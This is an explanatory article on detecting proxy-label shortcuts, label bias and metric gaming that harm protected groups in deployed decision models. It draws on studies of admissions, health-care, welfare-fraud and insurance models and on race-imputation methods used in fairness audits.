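# Detecting proxy-metric shortcuts that harm protected groups in deployed decision models

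## How a model can score well and still harm a group

A decision model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose score helps an organisation decide how to treat a person. Hospitals use these models to pick patients for extra care, employers to sort job applicants, lenders to grant or refuse credit, and public agencies to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Developers build a model by using software to find patterns in records of past cases that they can apply to new ones. They then judge the model by how closely its predictions match other records that they held back.

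A close match between a model's predictions and the records provides limited reassurance, because the records rarely contain what the decision is about. For example, a hospital that wants to know who is ill has billing records, and a court that wants to know who will commit another crime has arrest records. A model may predict bills or arrests very well and still put a protected group at an unfair disadvantage, without the accuracy figures showing it. A protected group consists of people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment.

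### From past records to a decision

For *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) built an admissions model as a research exercise, using 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Each application included a CV, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays. Admissions officers had already given each applicant a score between 4 and 20.

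The programme wants capable students, so capability is the intended outcome. Because no file records it directly, a developer has to train the model to predict a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the intended outcome. The natural choice here is the officers' score. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) list similar pairs from other fields in *Ground(less) Truth*: re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, loan default for creditworthiness, and a supervisor's review for job performance.

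Isley and colleagues used software to turn each applicant's documents into about a thousand numbers that represent the content of the text, and used these as the model's inputs. They left gender out, since a university probably could not lawfully include it, but traces of it remained because a CV may mention a sorority or a women's college. An input that carries information about group membership is called a proxy feature. It is easy to confuse with a proxy label, which stands in for the outcome.

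Training then finds the weights on those thousand numbers that best reproduce the officers' scores. The researchers used the trained model to predict a score for every applicant, ranked the applicants by that score, and admitted the top 20%, or about 222 people. Near the cut-off, a tiny difference in predicted score decides who gets a place.

Isley and colleagues then deliberately biased the training labels. They treated the officers' scores as the truth, added a random amount averaging *b* points to every man's score, subtracted a similar amount from every woman's, and trained the model on the altered scores. As *b* rose from 0 to 2.5, the share of women in the admitted class fell almost to zero, and the average true score of the class also fell. A developer who had only the altered scores would have had little reason to worry, because the models built on the thousand text numbers matched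 those scores more closely than a rival model that used only 396 criteria drawn up with the admissions staff. The rival was more accurate when measured against the true scores. Because the researchers invented the bias and chose its size, the experiment cannot establish how common such bias is, but it does show that a developer can pick the worse model by choosing the one with the best test result.

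### Shortcuts

A pupil who memorises a history textbook can do very well in a multiple-choice exam while understanding little history. The answers are correct, but the pupil did not reach them in the way the examiner intended, and an essay question would show this. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce the term "shortcut learning", which covers failures that researchers had described for decades under other names, such as dataset bias. In a decision model, a shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but is not a sound basis for the intended judgement.

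A model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The diagnoses in the training data were correct, but some hospitals' scans showed a distinctive metal token, from which the model could identify the hospital. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the model could make fairly good predictions by identifying the hospital, with little information about the patient's lungs.

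Developers usually split their records at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts then contain the same misleading cues, such as the metal tokens, so the shortcut works equally well in each. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a rule that succeeds on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ from it systematically. The danger to a protected group is greatest when the pattern behind the shortcut holds for most people but not for that group, or when the pattern itself reflects group membership.

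### Label bias

Suppose a manager habitually rates disabled staff below colleagues who do the same work equally well. A model that predicts the manager's ratings will rate disabled applicants lower too, and the more accurate its predictions are, the more closely it will reproduce the manager's bias. This can happen without the model using a shortcut, because the error is in the ratings themselves. Label bias occurs when the relation between the proxy label and the intended outcome differs between groups. This difference matters for a ranking because a manager who marks everybody down by one point leaves the order of the staff unchanged.

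Arrest records are a similarly flawed measure of crime. The Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness*, a chapter in a data-analysis textbook, gives the example of a study that uses new arrests to measure new crimes. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, it will have more recorded arrests even if crime is equal in both. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a US health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness as "competently predicting the wrong thing".

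An employer who wants software to find "good" employees must first define "good" as something measurable, which data miners call the target variable. Long tenure, high sales and good reviews would each select different people. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), presented to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, points out that reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and that each definition may affect protected groups differently. A harmful choice can therefore enter before anyone has trained a model, and without any intent to discriminate. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an article on American employment discrimination law that has strongly influenced the legal literature on this problem, makes the same argument.

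Choosing a label is harder when a decision has more than one intended outcome. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of child welfare screening, where officials may want to reduce both immediate danger and the long-term risk of neglect. A label that captures only one of these can measure it accurately and still lead to bad decisions about families whose children face the other.

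### Metric gaming

When officials judged English schools by how many pupils reached grade C in their exams at sixteen, many schools concentrated on pupils at the border between C and D. The published figure can then rise even if pupils further from the border learn no more than before. This is metric gaming, which means improving a measured number without improving what it is meant to measure. It differs from label bias in its timing, because the number may have been a fair measure until people began trying to raise it.

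Most people know Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...", but that wording came later. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975 when he said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

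A simple equation helps to explain why this happens. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from

measure = goal + discrepancy

and asks what happens to the goal as someone selects ever higher values of the measure. High values come partly from a high goal and partly from a lucky discrepancy. If the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of a top scorer's lead over the average is, on average, discrepancy. That is disappointing but harmless, since a higher measure still goes with a higher goal. The result changes if extreme discrepancies are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal. Among the very top scorers, a higher measure then goes with a *lower* goal. Decision models often act on just that top slice, and a correlation calculated over the whole population can look healthy while the relation at the top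 has reversed.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classified the ways a measure can fail under pressure into four kinds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the mildest, regressional failure, with a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone, although height is only imperfectly related to skill. In extremal failure, selection is so strong that it reaches cases where the old relation no longer holds. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the other two. A causal failure happens when someone changes the measure directly without achieving the goal, as when a hospital shortens stays by sending patients home before they have recovered. An adversarial failure is deliberate, such as an applicant copying phrases from the job advertisement into a CV. The other three can happen without anyone cheating, because a development team that tries hundreds of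 models and keeps the one with the best test score is also selecting on a measure, and risks choosing a model partly because its score overstates its quality.

Gaming a model's score harms a protected group when its members have less opportunity to do it. If applicants who can pay for coaching learn which phrases raise the score, those who cannot pay will rank lower without being any worse at the job.

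### Telling the faults apart

A model can favour one group for different reasons, and these are easy to confuse. Amazon trained a model on past hiring decisions to rate CVs and found that it favoured men. Geirhos and colleagues call this shortcut learning, because the model inferred gender from clues such as the names of women's colleges. The usual explanation is that the past decisions were biased, which would make it a case of label bias. Isley and colleagues suggest another possibility. If the inputs left out something that mattered for the job and differed between men and women, the model could have used signs of gender as a substitute, even if the past decisions were fair.

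Their own admissions data contain both effects, and they could separate them because they had injected the label bias themselves. They made a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of each application by switching names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the predicted scores. Their theory puts the average gap in men's favour at

gap = −0.64 + 2*b* × 0.91

The first term is the gap when the model trains on the officers' real scores. It favours women by 0.64 points, with a wide margin of error of 0.56. A richer set of inputs nearly eliminated it, which suggests that the model had been using gender in place of missing information. The second term, which comes from the biased label, is the injected difference between men and women, 2*b*, multiplied by how far the switched cues moved the model's estimate that an applicant was a man (0.91, where 1 would be a complete change). At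 *b* = 2.5 the total gap is about 3.9 points on a scale from 4 to 20. At *b* = 0.35 the two terms cancel, so an auditor who switched the names and pronouns would find no gap even though the model has both a shortcut and a biased label.

No one check will therefore do for all three faults. The table lists the main ones and the fault at which each aims.

| Check | Main target | What the checker does |
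|---|---|---|
| Documenting the outcome, label and data | Label bias | Writes down what the decision is about and why the chosen label should stand for it |
| Comparing selections, errors and calibration between groups | No single fault | Looks for a gap between groups, whose cause then needs further work |
| Checking the label against a reference measure | Label bias | Compares the label, group by group, with a second measure of the intended outcome collected independently |
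| Testing for shortcuts | Shortcuts | Changes or removes a suspected pattern, or tries the model on data from elsewhere |
| Looking for gamed metrics | Metric gaming | Asks whether the outcome improved along with the number |
| Monitoring live use | Metric gaming, and shortcuts that stop working | Repeats the comparisons as people and conditions change |

### Why deleting the protected trait is not enough

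Removing race, sex or age from the inputs, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", stops a model from using those columns directly but fixes none of the three faults. Deleting a column for race would have left the metal token in the X-rays, because the token was not a protected trait. A biased performance review stays biased whatever the developer does to the inputs, and people can still coach applicants.

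Leaving group membership out of a model's inputs often fails even to hide it from the model. Isley and colleagues trained a second model to guess applicants' gender from the thousand numbers representing each application's text, none of which recorded gender. Given a randomly chosen man and woman, the model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the researchers rewrote the applications to remove names, pronouns and other gendered words, it could still do so 81.3% of the time.

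In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tested credit models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, excluding sensitive traits from the inputs. A simple model still selected people from a marginalised ethnic and socio-economic group at 0.67 times the rate of the comparison group. A neural network predicted default more accurately, but its ratio was lower, at 0.58. These results show that excluding sensitive traits does not guarantee similar selection rates, but they do not identify the cause, which could be a shortcut, a biased label or a real difference in repayment.

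The effect of label bias also depends on how well the remaining inputs predict group membership. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones in standard research datasets, only for the disadvantaged group and only in the training data. In one dataset, the label records whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the remaining inputs predict gender very well. Before any labels were changed, the model correctly identified high-earning men at a rate 8 percentage points higher than high-earning women. Changing a fifth of the women's favourable labels widened the gap to 21 points, and changing all of them widened it to 55. In two datasets whose inputs predicted race only weakly, the gap between groups did not grow significantly even when every favourable label was changed.

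In one of those two datasets, on employment, the false labels lowered the model's success rate for both groups. The gap between the groups stayed small because the model could not easily tell them apart. Hiding the group can thus make label bias harder to see without making the labels any more accurate.

A developer could also delete the proxy features, but many of them are useful. Barocas and Selbst describe how the company Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors of whether an employee would leave. Because many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can also indicate race. Evolv stopped using distance, although other firms kept it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how closely an input must correlate with a protected trait before it becomes worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify keeping it.

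The model built on 396 admissions criteria comes closest to solving the problem. Its inputs revealed little about gender, and switching the gender cues barely changed its predictions. Isley and colleagues then tested a different label bias that rewarded applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. Because degree subject was one of the legitimate criteria, the model gave it too much weight, and the quality of the admitted class fell as the reward grew.

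## Documenting the intended outcome, the label and the data

An organisation needs to examine a model's label even if it has chosen the inputs carefully. It can do much of this before running any tests, by writing down what each model should predict, what it does predict, and where the data came from.

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) describe this work in four steps: list the models in use, screen them for bias, retrain or withdraw those that fail, and set up permanent oversight. The guide, from the Chicago Booth business school, draws on their work with dozens of health-care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. The most common fault they found was a model aimed at the wrong target. They warn that no basic check will reveal this fault, so somebody has to state the right target first.

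### Listing the models and their targets

Organisations often have no central list of their models, and staff may not think of a risk score as a model at all. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore count as a model any number given to a decision-maker to inform a decision, including simple points-based scores. They suggest asking staff across the organisation open questions about how they make decisions, and searching databases for column names containing words such as "score", "risk" or "index". A senior executive, whom they call the steward, is then responsible for the list and keeps it current with help from a varied committee that includes members of the affected groups.

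For each model, the steward's team records an "ideal target" (the intended outcome) and an "actual target" (the proxy label). The actual target can be hard to find. In one example, the head of a population health team describes a model as a "risk engine" and, when asked which variable it predicts, says that it predicts risk. The developer's promotional material shows that it predicts a patient's medical costs over the next year. To find the ideal target, the steward's team asks what decision the score informs. The score helps decide who should join a programme of extra care, so the model ought to predict health needs that extra care could meet.

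The team enters both targets in a four-column table, with a judgement about whether the gap between them could harm a group. These are four of the six examples that Obermeyer and colleagues give:

| Model's use | Ideal target | Actual target | Why the gap could harm a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients for extra care | Health needs, and benefit from the programme | Total cost of care | Spending is lower for Black patients with the same needs |
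| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| Scheduling clinic appointments | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some groups face more barriers to attending |
| Targeting preventive care | Onset of a new disease | A diagnosis code in an insurance transaction | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance |

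They rate the risk as high in all six examples. The table therefore shows what a bad label looks like, with little to help readers recognise an acceptable one. The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues recommend in *Ground(less) Truth*, can help with the last column. The team imagines a model that predicts the proxy label perfectly and asks what would still worry them. A perfect forecast of missed appointments, for example, would still penalise patients who had no way of getting to the clinic.

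### How developers choose labels

A wrong prediction target is often a compromise that a team made early and then forgot. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they had chosen what to predict. Measurement textbooks advise researchers to define a concept, design a way to measure it and then collect the data. The interviewees mostly worked in reverse, starting with the data they had and looking for something in it to use as a target.

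The interviewees weighed a label's validity against how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what it cost, and whether it would work elsewhere. Many were flexible about validity but strict about prediction. One went ahead with a project only if the model could rank a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one at least 70% of the time. Validity has no comparable single number, so it is easier to compromise on. Some also borrowed labels from earlier projects. One, working on university admissions, suggested predicting whether a student's college grades would average above 3.0, because other teams had done so.

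The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, so the study cannot show how common these habits are. It does suggest that a record should name the labels a team rejected and explain why, so that a later reviewer can see whether the team dropped a more valid label because a model could not predict it well.

### Tracing a label back to its source

To trace a label, a reviewer asks who recorded it, under what rule and for what purpose, and whose cases never entered the records. France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, has published enough about one model to answer most of these questions. The agency's local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households a month, and the model helps them choose which households to check for overpayments. In 2024 the model accounted for under 1% of all checks but 46% of inspectors' in-person checks.

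According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), a file counts as positive if the household was overpaid by at least €600 over a period of at least six months. The labels come from an annual survey in which local offices check 6,000 randomly chosen files. The survey is meant to estimate errors across all recipients, and France's national audit office examines it when certifying the accounts. CNAF used two years of the survey, or 12,000 files, of which 18% were positive. Random selection is a strength because labels drawn only from files already under suspicion would reflect the suspicions of whoever picked them.

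The rule that defines the label matters as much as the sampling. CNAF kept the €600 threshold from its 2018 model although benefits have since risen with inflation, and it acknowledges that the threshold now covers more people. Underpaid households are not labelled positive. CNAF's reason is that about 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. But underpayments still make up a quarter of the money its checks correct. The survey samples only recipients, so it misses people who never claimed a benefit they were due.

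Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* quotes a training manual for the previous model, which justified the label as "neither too rare nor too frequent" and as covering 98% of fraudulent payments. The first reason concerns ease of modelling. The second means that the label covers nearly all fraud, but it doesn't show what share of labelled cases are fraudulent. CNAF reports that 7% of the checks prompted by the model in 2024 found fraud, while Lighthouse Reports found that 35% of the households flagged since 2019 had to repay money. If both figures applied to the same checks, about one in five repayment cases would involve fraud.

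Tracing is harder when an agency withholds the details. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The public record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, names a senior official responsible for the model, but describes the label only as based on "historic Advances outcome data". The department cited a freedom-of-information exemption to withhold its descriptions of the training data, how it collected the data and how well the data represent claimants.

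A separate fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if a member of staff then refused the payment. Staff do not see the risk score or know that the model made the referral, which should stop them from following it. But a refusal is still an official's decision, not an independent finding of fraud. If the department trained the model on such refusals, and staff demanded more proof from one group than from another, the model would learn that difference from the labels.

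### Five sources of target variable bias

Guerdan and colleagues use the term "target variable bias" for any systematic difference between the intended outcome and the proxy label. The term is broader than "label bias" because the difference need not vary between groups. They identify five sources of this bias, which a reviewer can check in turn after tracing a label.

Outcome measurement error occurs when the label misstates the outcome. For example, re-arrest is an inaccurate label if police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same marijuana offences. The harm depends on the pattern of error. Random error that affects everybody alike is the least troublesome, because a model can still learn the right average from enough cases. If positive cases are mislabelled more often than negative ones, the model's estimates will be inaccurate for everyone. Error that depends on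 membership of a protected group is called label bias.

Intervention effects arise when past decisions changed the outcome. Suppose that every student with a certain record would fail without tutoring, and that a college tutored half of them, who all passed. The records show a failure rate of 50%, so a model would estimate these students' risk of failure at 50%, although it is 100% without tutoring. A college that used the model to allocate tutoring could pass over the students whom tutoring helps most.

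Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for people who received a particular earlier decision. For example, a court can learn whether defendants reoffend on bail only if a judge released them. Selection bias makes these gaps in the data worse when the earlier decisions favoured some groups. If judges refused bail to one group more often, the records contain fewer outcomes for that group, and a model will tend to predict re-arrest less accurately for its members.

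Confounding occurs when something missing from the data influences both the decision and the outcome. For example, a child welfare worker may hear a detail over the phone that prompts an investigation and also signals danger to the child. Without that detail, a model cannot separate the effect of the investigation from the effect of the danger, and standard statistical corrections cannot fully separate them either.

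Measurement error can affect any label, whereas the other four sources matter only if the decision can change the outcome or determine whether anyone observes it. CNAF's survey deals well with selective labels and selection bias because the offices checked files chosen at random, but it doesn't protect against measurement error. If the intended outcome is fraud, a label that counts honest mistakes measures the wrong thing even in a random sample.

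### Data bias profiles

Written answers depend on how candid and knowledgeable the respondents are, so some researchers want to add measurements. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases but does not specify a method. Ceccon and colleagues, whose experiments with altered labels we described in the previous section, propose a "data bias profile" with one number each for under-representation, label bias and the strength of proxy features.

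They first tested how much each problem matters. To create under-representation, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data while leaving the test data intact. They then measured the gap between groups in the share of positive cases that the model correctly identified. The gap grew significantly in only two of eight comparisons. In the income data, it rose from 8 percentage points to only 9 when 80% of women were removed, but to 21 when all were removed. In a set of chest X-rays, it rose from 1 point to 6.

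False labels did far more damage. When Ceccon and colleagues changed a fifth of the women's positive labels in the X-ray data to negative, the gap rose from 1 point to 9, and when they changed all of them it reached 48. The X-rays also contained the strongest proxy features. The researchers measured proxy strength as the admissions study did, by how often a second model could tell a random member of one group from a random member of the other, so a score of 0.5 is chance. The X-rays scored 0.998 for gender. The employment data, in which false labels had little effect on the gap, scored 0.68 for race. To check whether proxy strength was responsible, the researchers removed the inputs most closely linked to gender from the income data, one at a time. As proxy strength fell, false labels widened the gap less.

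Their results also suggest that collecting more data on under-represented groups, as is commonly advised, may not help when the labels are bad. When a fifth of the positive labels were false, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training produced a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so they do not justify excluding anyone. When high-quality data on disadvantaged groups is scarce, Ceccon and colleagues advise prioritising its use for testing over training.

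In the profile itself, under-representation is simply the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share, and proxy strength is the measure described above. Label bias is harder to capture without a second source of information. Ceccon and colleagues use what they call the separation difference:

separation difference = ½ × [(*A* − *B*) + (*C* − *D*)]

Each letter is the probability that the model scores a positive case above a negative one. For *A*, the positive case comes from the advantaged group and the negative case from the disadvantaged group. For *B*, the groups are swapped. Both cases come from the advantaged group for *C* and from the disadvantaged group for *D*. With invented values of 0.90, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.79, the result is ½ × (0.20 + 0.06) = 0.13, which means the model ranks cases more accurately when the positives come from the advantaged group.

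As the researchers added false labels, the measure rose in nearly every dataset but barely moved in one on reoffending. A high value is a reason to investigate the label, but it cannot prove bias, because a real difference between the groups may produce the same value. Ceccon and colleagues do not specify what value is too high, and they describe the profile as a prototype.

### A one-page record

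*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the field has no standard method for documentation, but lists several formats, including datasheets and "nutrition labels" for datasets and model cards for models. Obermeyer and colleagues ask for documentation of at least the model's goal, including both targets and the risk of bias; its training data, including how the people in it differ from those the model now scores; and its performance on both targets for each underserved group.

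The record below follows that list and adds the questions for tracing a label. The agency, the model and all the figures are fictional.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and decision | Claim Risk Score: selects 2,000 housing-benefit claims a month for investigation |
| Who answers for it | Director of Benefits |
| Intended outcome | The claimant knowingly took money to which they had no right |
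| Proxy label | An investigator closed the case with an overpayment of £500 or more |
| Who recorded the label, and under what rule | Investigators, using a 2019 manual. If a claimant does not reply within 14 days, the whole payment counts as an overpayment |
| Original purpose of the label | Recovering debts |
| Labels rejected | Conviction for fraud: only 40 cases a year, too few to train a model |
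| Training data | 30,000 investigations from 2022 to 2025, which began with tip-offs or staff referrals; 6,000 positive |
| Whose cases are missing | The 270,000 claims that nobody investigated; people who never claimed |
| Group membership known | Age: 100% of claimants. Disability: 41%. Ethnicity: 23% |
| Proxy strength | 0.88 for disability, among claimants who gave an answer |
| Performance on the proxy label | Ranks a positive case above a negative one 81% of the time |
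| Performance on the intended outcome | Not measured |
| Risk of label bias | High: some disabled claimants need more than 14 days to reply |

A reader can find serious faults here without further data. The intended outcome is deliberate fraud, but a claimant who was in hospital when the letter arrived gets the same label as someone who lied. The high proxy strength is another concern because the model could infer disability from its other inputs. The training data also reflect whom neighbours and staff chose to report.

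The record also shows where data on protected groups is missing. The agency doesn't know the disability status of 59% of its claimants, so it cannot reliably compare disabled claimants with others. DWP had the same problem with its real model. It analyses answers to its optional equality questions only if at least 70% of claimants have responded, and the response rate among claimants the model flagged as high risk was below that. Age was therefore the only protected trait it could assess.

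### Why a complete record can still describe a harmful label

Suppose the fictional agency corrects all these faults. It drops the 14-day rule, draws a random sample of claims for training, and persuades nearly everyone to answer the question about disability. Every entry in the record is now complete and accurate, but the label still covers honest mistakes as well as fraud.

In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 disabled claimants and 20 of 1,000 other claimants cheat. Disabled claimants have to report more changes in their care and income, so 180 of them make an honest mistake of £500 or more, compared with 80 of the others. The label counts both cheating and honest mistakes, so it is positive for 200 disabled claimants and 100 others. A model that predicts the label perfectly will flag disabled claimants twice as often, although the two groups cheat at the same rate. A reader could learn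 from the record that the label includes mistakes, but not that mistakes account for the whole difference, because the investigators did not record intent. Finding that out would require testing the label against other data.

An agency can also remove the mismatch on paper by rewriting the intended outcome. If the fictional agency changed "fraud" to "overpayment", the two targets would match, but the model would flag the same people as before. Descriptions of the French model show how much a stated aim can vary. Lighthouse Reports describes the model as an attempt to predict fraud. CNAF told the journalists that the goal was to classify files by complexity, and in its 2026 document it says the aim is to find errors, not fraud. Each description implies a different standard for judging the same label.

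CNAF did much of what good documentation requires when it rebuilt the model. It excluded gender, nationality and address, published the list of variables and their weights, and consulted a new ethics committee. Minutes of an October 2025 committee meeting record that the new model outperformed the old one, partly because more of the files it selected contained an overpayment of at least €600 over six months. Such an overpayment is also the model's proxy label, so we cannot tell from the improvement whether the label was a good choice.

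The choice itself remains disputed. A working group of CNAF's ethics committee concluded in November 2025 that variables reflecting a household's economic situation were unavoidable, because many benefits depend on income, and that the only alternative was to check files at random. It found no direct discrimination against single parents. A coalition of claimants' groups, unions and rights organisations has been challenging the system in France's highest administrative court since 2024. The coalition maintains that the system deliberately targets the poorest people, in a statement issued after CNAF had published the model's source code (SAF, *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF*, 2026).

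## Establishing who belongs to which group

Many organisations, like the fictional benefits agency in the previous section, lack the group membership data an auditor needs to compare how a model treats each group. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of research on this problem, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) attribute the gaps to legal restrictions and people's reluctance to answer. EU data protection law, for example, restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin and religion, although Article 4a of the EU AI Act allows a conditional exception for finding and correcting bias. Job applicants in fields dominated by the other gender may withhold their gender for fear of discrimination.

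An auditor without this information has four main options.

| Method | What the auditor receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Each person's own answer | People who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Linkage by a statistics office | Totals for each group, without names | The auditor can study only the breakdowns that the office releases |
| Imputation from name and address | An estimated probability for each person | Errors can hide a gap between groups or exaggerate it |
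| Clustering without group data | Sets of similar people whom the model treats differently | The sets may not correspond to any protected group |

Self-report gives the best evidence about the people who answer, and researchers use it to judge the other methods. Missing answers can still distort a comparison if people's chance of answering is related to the decision. Suppose a model flags 300 of 1,000 disabled claimants for investigation, and 40% of the flagged claimants answer a question about disability, compared with 80% of the rest. The auditor then sees 120 flagged claimants among the 680 known to be disabled, a rate of 18% instead of the true 30%.

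### Estimating race from a surname and an address

American lenders may not discriminate by race, and for most loans other than mortgages they may not ask applicants their race. Regulators and researchers therefore often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that health researchers developed in 2008. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes how the method spread to lending cases, including one in 2013 in which federal agencies ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million over the pricing of car loans. Republican congressional staff called the evidence "junk science". Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have since considered similar methods.

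BISG combines two pieces of information using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. The first is the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, which usually comes from census tables. The second is the share of each group's total population that lives in the person's area. For a person with surname *s* living in area *g*, the probability of belonging to group *r* is

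P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(*r* | *s*) is the probability of belonging to group *r* given the surname *s*. The table shows an invented example.

| Group | Share of people with this surname | Members living in this area, per 100,000 in the group | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.40 | 30 | 12.00 | 79% |
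| White | 0.55 | 5 | 2.75 | 18% |
| Other | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 | 3% |

Based on the surname alone, the person is probably White. But a Black person is six times as likely as a White person to live in this area, so the address reverses the estimate. Each probability is the group's product divided by the total of 15.25. The calculation uses the share of each group that lives in the area rather than the area's racial mix. The surname figures already reflect group sizes, so using the area's mix would count them twice.

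The formula is correct only if, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. Xin and colleagues think this assumption is often implausible, since relatives who share a surname may live near one another. BIFSG, a newer version of the method, also uses first names. It multiplies each group's product by the share of that group with the person's first name. If 2 in 1,000 Black people, 6 in 1,000 White people and 4 in 1,000 others have that first name, the probability that the person is Black falls from 79% to 56%.

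### How wrong labels can hide a gap

Many auditors convert these probabilities into labels by assigning each person to the most likely group. Even a moderate number of wrong labels can make a biased model appear acceptable. If two groups of 1,000 people have true selection rates of 60% and 40%, the impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) is 0.67, below the 0.8 that auditors commonly use as a warning threshold.

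Suppose the auditor assigns a random quarter of each group to the other. The apparent first group now contains 750 real members, of whom the model selected 450, and 250 people from the second group, of whom it selected 100. Its selection rate appears to be 550 out of 1,000, or 55%. By the same calculation, the second group's rate appears to be 45%. The impact ratio rises to 0.82 and passes the 0.8 threshold, although the model's decisions have not changed. An error rate of about 22% would have been enough to reach the threshold.

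Errors that are related to the outcome can have the opposite effect. BISG relies partly on addresses, so it may mislabel a Black person in a rich, mostly White area as White, and a White person in a poor, mostly Black area as Black. If the model favours people from rich areas, these errors add selected people to the apparent White group and rejected people to the apparent Black group. Suppose again that a quarter of each group has the wrong label, but the model selected 70% of the mislabelled Black people and 30% of the mislabelled White people. With the same true rates of 60% and 40%, the apparent rates become 70% and 30%, and the impact ratio falls to 0.43.

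### Imputed race in an insurance audit

Xin and colleagues found both effects in a single dataset. They used BIFSG to label 1.85 million registered voters in North Carolina, whose self-reported race was on public record. The labels matched the self-reports 81% of the time, but BIFSG labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 self-identified Black voters (32%) as White. An auditor can miss an error this large by choosing the wrong accuracy figure. Of the voters BIFSG labelled Black, 74% identified as Black, but only 65% of self-identified Black voters received that label.

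The researchers then assigned each voter the average car-insurance premium quoted for a driver with a clean record and a standard car who was the same age and sex and lived in the same postal area. They compared premiums using a regression with race as the only factor, which is equivalent to comparing group averages. The average premium was $2.66 a month higher for voters who reported their race as Black than for those who reported it as White.

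To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's true group and repeated the comparison with the imputed labels. Each labelled group's average is then

average for a label = sum over true groups of (share of the labelled group × true group's average)

About 22% of the voters labelled Black were White, which lowered that group's average to $2.08 above the true White average. The group labelled White included many Black voters, which raised its average by $0.37. The gap between the two labelled groups was therefore $1.71, about a third smaller than the true gap.

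With the actual premiums and the same labels, however, the gap was $3.42, well above the true figure. Most of the labelling errors followed the racial make-up of each area, and premiums also varied by area. After adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with imputed race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74). For Hispanic voters, using imputed race reduced the unadjusted gap from $3.55 to $3.32. An auditor therefore cannot correct for imputed race by assuming that it always understates a gap.

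These figures probably exaggerate the problem for audits in which location matters less. The premiums varied only with area, age and sex, so a voter's address strongly influenced both their imputed race and their premium. Xin and colleagues recommend using imputed race as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination. They suggest that trusted third parties could link decisions to real demographic data without giving those data to insurers.

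### Keeping the probabilities

Turning probabilities into labels causes some of the error. A person with a 56% chance of being Black and another with a 99% chance both receive the label "Black", so the auditor can no longer tell the two cases apart. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) cites a study of North Carolina voters by Dong and colleagues, who found that a commercial file undercounted African-American voters by 28.2 percentage points. They attributed 11.9 of those points to using labels instead of probabilities.

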